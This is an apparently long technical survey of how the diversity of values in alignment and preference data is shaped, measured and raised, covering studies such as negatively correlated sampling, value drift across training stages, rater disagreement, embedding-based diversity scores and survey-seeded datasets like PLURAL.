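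The threshold for grouping can be looser than the threshold for deletion, because statements grouped by mistake stay in the dataset. If an embedding model wrongly groups "You should lie to her" with "You should not lie to her", both end up on the same side of the split. But a very loose threshold can link so many prompts that one group contains most of the data and can't be divided sensibly. A developer could then group prompts by the original situation, or break the longest chains of similar prompts by hand.

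Duplicates within the test set also give some questions extra weight and make the result look more precise than it is. After removing the overlapping prompts, Lin and colleagues had 22,561 pairs but only 12,554 distinct prompts. They averaged the results for each prompt, then weighted all prompts equally. If the results for pairs with the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 22,561 pairs would be worth about 16,000 independent ones under the discount formula for related statements.

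The right split also depends on what the developer wants to predict. If users will keep asking the same few questions about honesty, a random split may give a realistic estimate of everyday performance. A grouped split gives a better estimate for situations the model hasn't seen. A developer can report both scores, and a large gap between them would suggest the model relies heavily on familiar cases.

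## What do models learn when the data cover few values?

A preference pair can teach a model about a value only if its two answers differ on that value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort from the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. A person's choice between them shows whether they welcome religion in the reply. If both answers are secular, even a devout person's choice can't show this.

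The training formula shows why. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its features:

r(a) = Σ w_j · f_j(a).

Here f_j(a) is how strongly answer a shows feature j, such as warmth or religious content, and w_j is the weight that the model gives this feature. If annotators preferred a to b, and d = r(a) − r(b), then the loss for the pair changes with w_j at the rate

−(1 − σ(d)) · (f_j(a) − f_j(b)).

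When the two answers have the same religious content, the second factor is zero, so the pair has no effect on that weight. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because it only changes how many times the pair counts. In a real reward model, the scores for religious answers may still change because those answers share features with others, but the change wouldn't reflect what annotators think about religion.

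### Comparing people's preferences with models' answers

How much this matters depends on how varied models' answers are, so Zhang and colleagues compared those answers with people's preferences on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first scale runs from traditional, often religious values to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual autonomy.

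The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they prepared a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite ends of a scale, and added the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked their favourite of the four answers to each. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel scales.

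Each secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, each balanced choice 0.5, and each traditional or survival choice 0. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer and averaged each person's remaining scores. In every country, the scores clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost every model's average score fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure doesn't measure how many people would be happy with the answers. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models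 moved towards traditional and survival values.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales, each participant judged only about seven per scale. The score of someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would then vary by about 0.15 either way, so part of the spread among people is chance. People also chose among answers that the researchers had designed to differ, while the models wrote their own. But neither point explains why nearly all the models were on the same side of the middle.

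Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values in the answers when Zhang and colleagues tested three temperatures. A model can word its answers very differently and still give secular advice in all of them.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually show annotators at most four answers, each drawn independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four this way, 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 independent answers per prompt to include a traditional one 60% of the time, and more if some prompts almost never produce one.

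In negatively correlated sampling, once a set contains one type of answer, similar answers become less likely to join it. This method reaches 60% with four answers. Zhang and colleagues implemented it with a single request to one model: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." As with the lists of metaphors about time, writing all the answers in one reply helps the model avoid repeats. The share of sets with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the request doesn't mention either scale.

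To find out whether this improves learning, they took prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots, often about values. They made three versions with different candidate answers:

- independent answers from one Llama model
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from 21 models
- negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model

For each version, the GPT-4o judge picked the answer that better fitted a target value, such as tradition. The researchers used these labels to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods: examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's answers with each other).

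None of the methods worked well with independent answers. The judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original model's only slightly more often than chance. With negatively correlated answers, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. Prompting one model for varied answers also gave much better results than sampling 21 models independently, which fits the earlier finding that different models' answers tend to be alike.

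The improvement also appeared for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. The formula predicts this, since a pair of secular answers lacks the contrast a model needs to become either more secular or more religious.

A judge, rather than people, labeled the data, and the same judge evaluated the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is fair because they were comparing three sources of candidate answers, and any error in the judge affected all three. That seems right for the comparison, but human annotators care about many things at once and would give a weaker signal about any one value, so a developer shouldn't expect win rates this high from human labels.

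Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices collected with this method, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets a developer see how people disagree about the same answers. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether the same people dissent each time.

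Even with the new method, 40% of the sets in the coverage test had no traditional answer. The method also relies on what the model has learned about diverse values, so if it has learned only a caricature of a view, someone else has to write the answer for that view.

### Which training stage sets a model's values

A model trains on preference pairs fairly late and may already have settled into particular views by then. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. For each answer, GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that it supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

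Supervised fine-tuning changed these probabilities quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within about the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

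The datasets leaned the same way as the models trained on them. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals to take a side and 38% were balanced discussions. Models trained on WildChat therefore seem to be neutral largely because the chatbot that wrote the answers was cautious. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions and may not think of them as value data.

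Preference training came next. Bhatia and colleagues say that it changed the models' values little or not at all. They tested DPO, PPO (a common reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
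|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate action | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Some of these numbers aren't small. The rise of 0.27, for example, is larger than the rise in support for immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca. A fairer summary is that supervised fine-tuning had the largest effects and preference training sometimes had moderate ones.

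Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a narrow value gap between the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and reversed the labels in the other.

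Widening the gap made a large difference with DPO. The probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When they favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it, because DPO stays anchored to the model it starts from. But PPO produced no change in support and SimPO produced a rise of 0.15, both smaller than their effects with UltraFeedback. The evidence that a wider gap leads to more learning therefore comes mainly from DPO. The paper also lists a learning rate for DPO that is 20 times that of the other two methods, which could explain some of the difference.

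These experiments measure a model's average stance, not the number of values it uses. A model that moves from neutral to supportive may have replaced one narrow position with another. Still, a developer who diversifies only the preference pairs may be changing the less influential dataset.

### Whose ratings count, and what happens to disagreement

The people who rate the answers also affect what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and varied the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety training so that some would be offensive.

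People who saw the same answer gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The team's statistical model estimated that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on ratings from liberals or White participants scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants, respectively. The differences were small, at 0.035 to 0.049 on the scales used. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so we can't infer from the results which group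 would have been more satisfied. A model could match men's views of toxicity perfectly and still score worse if GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to women's views.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
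| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. That comparison isn't quite fair because using every rating gives about three times as much data, with 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers. Averaging is a better test because it leaves one label per answer, as the majority rating does, and it did almost as well as using every rating. The last row is weak evidence about consensus because only about 15% of the answers had unanimous ratings. Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity 22% more than the same ratings converted to agree or disagree, though the conversion dropped all the neutral ratings.

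The clearest trade-off came from adding a second value to the training data. A model trained with DPO only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243 on toxicity, while one trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness improved by 0.159. The second model's emotional awareness was no better, within the margin of error, than that of models trained for a single goal, so adding the second value had no clear benefit. With GRPO and the same two goals, both improvements were much smaller.

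Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improved safety and that developers needn't trade one for the other. Their results on averaging support this for toxicity. But because every rater saw answers from the same model, the study can't show what happens when a value is missing from the answers. A dataset may need both more varied raters and more varied answers, since they solve different problems.

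### Reward models and unusual tastes

A reward model trained on narrow data might learn one idea of what makes a good answer and apply it to everyone. Zhou and Li designed RMGAP to test this. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question in different styles. Language models then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request about a safety workshop for teenagers suits a chatty one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the reward model's rankings depend on wording.

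The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score for picking the right answer from all four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The top model on pairs came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which had gathered 40 million preference pairs, so a huge dataset evidently doesn't guarantee flexibility.

RMGAP is weaker evidence about values because it tests preferences for things like formality and technical detail, and the prompt makes clear what the user wants. A reward model could fail because it misses this information in the prompt, even if its training data covered a wide range of tastes. A model that adapts well to style might also still score one side of a moral question higher every time. Showing that narrow data caused a failure would require training the same reward model on narrower and broader datasets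 and comparing the scores.

### Moral advice that draws on few values

Finished models seem to use fewer values than people when they explain moral judgements. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts in neutral language, to make it harder for models to recognise them from training. They kept 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgements each. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had and gave reasons.

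Russo and colleagues identified the values in these reasons with a version of Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism, and then sorted its 3,783 different value expressions into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' mentions were much more concentrated. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

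Models also had trouble reflecting disagreement. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The two shares were close when people mostly agreed, but when people were almost evenly divided, the typical gap for the GPT models was 0.34. A model that gave the same verdict every time would have had a gap of about 0.5, so these models varied their verdicts somewhat, but much less than people did.

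The comparison is between about 32 different people and one model answering 32 times, and one person answering 32 times would probably repeat themselves too. The comparison still makes sense for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because its repetitive answers replace the variety they would get by asking each other. The models are now several generations old, with o3-mini among the better ones, so current models may behave differently.

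Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap without any training by adding values that people often mention on the topic to the prompt. This improved the match with people's judgements by 64.3% and raised the diversity of values by 13.1%. The models could evidently use a wider range of values than they did by default. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their sampling experiments.

### Is the data or the algorithm to blame?

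The training algorithm can also narrow a model, even when the data represent people perfectly. In the earlier example, seven people in ten preferred one answer, and training at a strength of 3 left the minority's answer with a probability of only 7%. Without any penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model that best met the training objective would never give the minority's answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how training that maximises only the expected reward concentrates a model on a few high-scoring answers and suppresses others that are equally valid.

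Penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point helps preserve diversity. In planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without this penalty. With it, the model kept some of the starting model's diversity but did less well on its training tasks. The penalty can't preserve diversity that the starting model didn't have, so its benefit depends on earlier training.

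*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the mathematical form of the objective. Common reinforcement learning methods minimise what statisticians call the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a)).

Here q(a) is the model's probability of giving answer a, and p(a) is the probability in the ideal solution. Suppose the ideal is to recommend candour half the time and kindness half the time. A model that always recommends candour has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the formula swapped p and q, the divergence would be infinite, because the model never recommends kindness. The form in use therefore gives only a mild penalty for leaving out a value. But the divergence is zero only when the model matches the ideal exactly, so a model that can match it reaches the minimum only by keeping every value in the ideal. The choice between the two forms matters most when training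 stops early or the model can't fit the ideal.

There is also direct evidence that training data affect output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. Its Think and Instruct branches went through the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The same training method led to different levels of diversity in the two branches, depending on the earlier data. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides variety, so this result doesn't show which property was responsible.

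The results of Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion, since all four of their methods failed with one set of candidate answers and worked with another. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, three algorithms trained on the same pairs gave different results. These findings are compatible. No algorithm can learn people's preferences about a value if the data contain no contrast on it, but when the data do contain that contrast, the algorithm and its settings determine how much of the minority's view survives.

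Studies that compare models before and after alignment usually can't separate the effects of the data from those of the algorithm, because both change together. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of small models, each with an aligned and a less aligned version. In one test, 150 simulated people named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. The test measured how much individuals differed from each other beyond the variation in one person's own answers. Real people scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Alignment was associated with a further drop of about 0.5.

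That drop is statistically clear but small compared with the gap between models and people. Most of the gap therefore existed before the final stage of alignment, and might come from earlier training or from how the researchers simulated people. Murthy and colleagues suggest that pairwise feedback may constrain models too narrowly, but they didn't test this. Associating colours with words is also very different from moral judgement. Their second test was closer to it because it involved judging which politicians were most alike. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, whereas the models generally didn't.

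*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) found a smaller loss of diversity. Nair and Wang had models from five families write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about moral dilemmas and public issues. They sorted the arguments by value and measured how far a compression program could shrink each group, since repetitive text shrinks more. For most models and values, diversity was about the same or slightly lower after alignment. They conclude that alignment can preserve the different perspectives associated with a value.

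This doesn't contradict the studies that found fewer values. Nair and Wang measured variety within each value, so a model that discussed only five values in many different words would score well. A compression program also treats a paraphrase largely as new text. They also found that the values a model favoured in short answers were only weakly related to those it put first in long ones. They suspect that less favoured values tend to drop out when a model can give only a few arguments. If so, short candidate answers may hide differences that annotators would have cared about.

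## How is the diversity of value data measured, and what raises it?

A claim that a dataset is diverse means little unless the developer names the measure. Most published scores measure variation in wording or topic. A set of arguments can score as varied on a compression-based measure, for example, even when a count of the values in it finds only a few. Someone usually has to identify the values in a dataset before measuring their diversity.

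### The effective number of values

Suppose a dataset has ten statements, of which seven are about honesty, two about loyalty and one about fairness. A plain count gives three values, and would still give three if there were 7,000 statements about honesty. The effective number of values takes the shares into account. It is the number of equally common values that would give the same variety. If p_i is the share of statements that express value i, then

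H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and the effective number is e^H.

The entropy, H, is 0.80 here, so the effective number of values is about 2.2. Keeping one statement per value makes the three shares equal and raises the effective number to 3. This increase comes entirely from better balance, since no new values were added to the dataset.

Like equal weighting, this measure depends on how finely the labeller divides values. Relabelling the seven honesty statements as three about candour, two about accuracy and two about keeping promises would raise the effective number from 2.2 to 4.7. Scores for two datasets are therefore comparable only if the same person or program labelled both in the same way.

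### Scores based on wording

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "You should be honest with your friend" and "You ought to be honest with your friend" contain 13 two-word sequences, of which 9 are different, for a score of 0.69. Replacing the second sentence with "Friends owe each other the truth" raises the score to the maximum of 1, even though the two sentences still express the same value.

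The compression ratio is a dataset's original size divided by its compressed size, so a high ratio indicates low diversity. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it the other way round, apparently by mistake. Developers can also use the same entropy formula with the frequencies of words instead of values. However, replacing words with synonyms can then raise the score without making the values more diverse.

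Random strings of letters score high on all three measures because they rarely repeat, barely compress and have high entropy. Scores based on meaning are better at ignoring paraphrases, but bad text also raises them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested both kinds of score on generated sentences and found that every score was higher, on average, for low-quality sets than for high-quality ones.

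### Scores based on embeddings

The mean embedding distance is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of items. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is computed from a table of the same similarities, with one row and one column per item. Dividing every entry by the number of items gives a table whose eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is e to the power of the entropy of those eigenvalues. If every pair of items is either identical or completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind of item, and the score equals the effective number.

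The table below shows these scores for the ten statements. For simplicity, it uses a similarity of 0 between statements of different values and 0.8 between paraphrases of the same value, though similarities from real embeddings vary more.

| Dataset | Effective number of values | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, two and one exact copies | 2.2 | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| The same, but paraphrased | 2.2 | 0.61 | 4.1 |
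| Paraphrased, plus one line of gibberish | 2.2 | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| One statement for each of the three values | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| One statement for each of ten values | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Paraphrasing nearly doubles the Vendi score, and adding the gibberish raises it further. The effective number of values stays at 2.2 only because the labeller ignores the gibberish. Deduplicating the paraphrases lowers the Vendi score from 4.1 to 3.0 but raises the effective number of values. The mean distance is flawed in a different way, because it doesn't distinguish three values from ten.

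Average distance can also miss duplication altogether. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a dataset of 10,000 examples by copying 100. Its distance score was 0.634, the same as that of 10,000 examples drawn at random, because copying every item about equally often barely changes the average distance. The Vendi score, however, fell by about 97%.

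Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such scores more systematically. They built series of datasets that varied in only one property: the number of categories, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how different the categories were. They checked whether each score ranked the datasets correctly. No score responded to just one of these properties. On Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic, the best score was Graph Entropy, which is computed from a graph that links the embeddings. Its average correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance.

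One score recommended for counting categories is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. This could be a poor choice for value data. Nine of the ten statements in the table have an exact copy, so their nearest neighbour is at distance 0 and the score is 0.1. Adding a copy of the fairness statement, the only one without a copy, would reduce the score to zero. Rankings also changed with the embedding model, and honesty and loyalty are probably harder to separate than two Wikipedia topics.

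Versions of the Vendi score differ in how much weight they give rare items. On the ten statements with exact copies, the version of order 0.5 gives 2.6, and the version of infinite order, which depends only on the largest share, gives 1.4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends a low order for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. *PLDiv* (2026) separates the two problems further with a score that changes when distinct meanings disappear but not when existing ones are repeated.

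### Measuring what is missing

None of these scores can show that a dataset is missing a particular value, such as saving face. Finding missing values requires comparing the dataset with a reference, such as a list of values, a survey or a collection of human answers. The simplest measure is the share of listed values that appear in the dataset at least once.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, propose a finer one. Let N be the average distance from each item to the nearest reference item, T the least average distance that the items would have to move to match the reference in its proportions, and κ the average distance between two reference items. Then

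fidelity = e^(−N/κ), and diversity = e^(−(T − N)/κ).

Off-topic text lowers fidelity, while missing or underrepresented reference items lower diversity. Suppose the reference contains honesty, loyalty, fairness and saving face in equal shares, and the distance between any two different values is 1. The ten statements then have a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.55. Keeping one statement per value raises diversity to 0.72, but it can reach 1 only if somebody adds a statement about saving face.

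Coverage and embedding scores can disagree. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) compared real datasets with synthetic ones made by a system called Simula. The real data were sometimes more and sometimes less diverse by embeddings, but they almost always covered less of a taxonomy of topics. However, Simula plans its data from a taxonomy, so the coverage measure favors it. Measuring coverage against a list drawn from people's own answers avoids some of that circularity. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks a crowd's answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answers cover. A developer could run the same check on a dataset.

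Measuring how well a dataset covers people requires choosing which groups to count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, shows how much datasets differ in this choice. SPICA's preference data divide Americans into four groups, based on whether they are Democrats or Republicans and whether they regularly take part in religious services. PERSONA uses invented people whose profiles follow US census statistics. A dataset could cover every group in either scheme and still include nobody from outside the US.

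### Do the scores predict how a trained model behaves?

Several recent studies have trained models on datasets with different diversity scores. Yang and colleagues made 53 datasets of 10,000 instructions and answers each, fine-tuned a Llama model on each dataset, and had GPT-4 grade the results. They repeated the test on a Qwen model with 25 datasets. The table gives the correlation between each diversity score and the grades.

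| Score | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Closeness of the whole source pool to the selected examples | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Total cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum, the team's own score, adds up each example's distances to the others, with more weight on near neighbours and on differences within crowded regions. Some of its lead may come from tuning, because Yang and colleagues designed it after seeing where the other scores failed on the Llama datasets, and changing one setting lowers its correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The Qwen result suggests that tuning doesn't explain the whole lead.

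In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models on reasoning data. Their diversity score, G-Vendi, represents each example by the direction in which training on it would change a small model's weights, rather than by an ordinary embedding. G-Vendi had a correlation of 0.90 with performance on unfamiliar mathematics tests, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi score on ordinary embeddings.

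They also built two sets of mathematics problems to find out why the scores differed, one from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people) and the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 examples from each, the set with more personas had the higher embedding score (24.5 against 22.0), but the model trained on it did much worse (38.2 against 54.8). Changing the personas had varied the stories but left the reasoning much the same. A value dataset could have the same problem if a nurse, a fisherman and a judge all ask for advice and receive the same lesson about honesty.

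Other results are less consistent. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the entropy of the words in training answers and a model's scores, but the average length of the answers correlated more strongly, at 0.73. Their own method for varying words still helped when they kept lengths about equal. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between their diversity measure and accuracy, though across only seven synthetic mathematics datasets. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* and found that diversity scores calculated from the images or patient records, without a reference dataset, had little relation to performance.

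*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the test closest to alignment, trained detectors of behaviours such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) on synthetic examples. Adding a diversity score to measures of quality improved predictions of how well the detectors worked, but the correlations never exceeded 0.49. None of these studies measured whether training on a more diverse dataset makes a model consider more values, which developers of value data would most want to know.

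### Seeding generation with survey answers

Giving the generator varied starting material can raise diversity. The seeds can be situations, as in ValuePrism, or a list of values, but the dataset will then lack any values the list omits. Surveys have the advantage that their answers come from real people in known proportions.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. They kept the 41 of its 59 question groups that concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. The questions they dropped included questions of fact, such as whether elections are rigged. They then sampled 100 respondents per country to match the population by sex, age and education.

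A language model received each respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions at a time. For each group, it wrote five triplets, each with a request for advice, a position the person should prefer and one they should reject. A second step expanded both positions into full, persuasive answers. In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels.

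The abstract reports about 500,000 triplets from 25 countries, but the paper lists 20 countries as released. At 100 × 41 × 5 = 20,500 triplets per country, the procedure would produce 410,000 triplets for 20 countries and 512,500 for 25.

For five countries, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify a respondent's country from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and whether respondents within a country varied as much as they did in the survey. They conclude that the data preserve differences both between and within countries. They also read 50 triplets and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

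A check for repetition compared the questions written for respondents with similar backgrounds and values. Only 3.3% of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.75. But in the example given of a pair at that threshold, two villagers in Zimbabwe face the same conflict of values in different scenarios: both ask whether caring for family should come before fighting for the country. The check therefore shows that the wording and situations vary, but not that the values do.

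The method may also exaggerate disagreement. Because the model is prompted to take sides and argue strongly for both positions, it may turn a respondent's mild opinion into an emphatic one. The model also generates the rejected answer to represent an opponent's view. This provides the contrast a preference pair needs, but no respondent has endorsed the argument.

### What training on PLURAL changed

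Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 prompts about nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. The team compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures.

The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India, from 1.30 points to 0.94). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. For Brazil, the team also trained two Qwen models, and their errors fell by just 6.0% and 6.7%. The GLOBE scores come from middle managers, so a model that matches them may not match the wider population.

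A further experiment tested whether the survey answers mattered. The team ran the same pipeline on personas that mentioned India, taken from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people. With about 5,000 triplets from each source, the personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey answers reduced it by 18.1%. This is good evidence for using real answers as seeds, though it covers only one country and one model.

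Next, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and chose the one more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL-trained model's answer over the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The team chose prompts on which the models' scores differed most, so the margins would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. About three quarters of the evaluators were men.

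Asking what is typical of a country may also reward stereotypes. One evaluator described a suggestion to create a family WhatsApp group as "quintessentially Indian". A Japanese evaluator wrote that their society emphasises harmony but they personally care more about individual expression. A model that gives every Japanese user the typical answer would serve that evaluator badly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the line between representing a culture and stereotyping it is unclear.

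Much of the diversity in the data also did not carry over to the models, a loss that measuring only the dataset would not have revealed. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differed by 0.49 points on average, while the five trained models differed by only 0.09, about 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers preserved 23% of the spread after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

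### Asking for several answers, and varying the contrast

PLURAL's generator writes its five triplets in one reply and is instructed to make the scenarios diverse. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test how much this approach helped, but it uses the same principle as negatively correlated sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used to get more varied values from a single model. A model asked for different values may produce stereotypes, such as a traditionalist who mentions God in every sentence. Annotators who reject such an answer may be objecting to the stereotype rather than the value. A developer could check for this by asking people who hold each view whether they recognise it in the answers.

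A different approach varies the method that produces the two answers in a preference pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PopAlign*, used six methods for each prompt:

- adding "helpful" or "harmful" style prefixes to the request
- showing the model examples of good or bad answers
- asking the model to think about what makes a good or bad answer before writing one
- comparing a large model with a small one
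- comparing a highly ranked model with a lower-ranked one
- comparing a first draft with a revised version

The method determines which answer in each pair is labeled as preferred, so nobody has to judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 91.5% of the labels when the model first assessed quality, but with only 55.5% when the preferred answer was a revision. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the labels on the revised pairs were close to arbitrary, and training on them teaches a preference that may not exist.

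Before training, a small Yi model won 11.8% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. It won 16.9% after DPO on pairs made with prefixes alone, and 19.0% after DPO on all six kinds of pair. On Arena Hard, a harder test, the six methods together scored 5.5, slightly below the 5.7 of a simpler method. Using six pairs per prompt may also have increased the amount of training data, which could explain part of any gain.

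For value data, the larger limitation is that all six contrasts pair a worse answer with a better one. They vary how the worse answer comes about but never set one reasonable value against another. A developer could adapt the third method by asking the model to consider what loyalty would recommend and then what fairness would, but people would have to supply the labels.

### Selecting a spread from a large pool

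A developer can also generate far more data than needed and keep a varied subset. Farthest-first selection repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far. Cluster sampling groups the pool by embedding and takes equal numbers from each group. Yang and colleagues compared such methods with random choice, selecting 10,000 examples each time. The scores combine two tests of helpfulness, and higher is better.

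| Selection method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Skip examples too close to those already chosen | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Equal numbers from each cluster | 1.32 | 1.06 |
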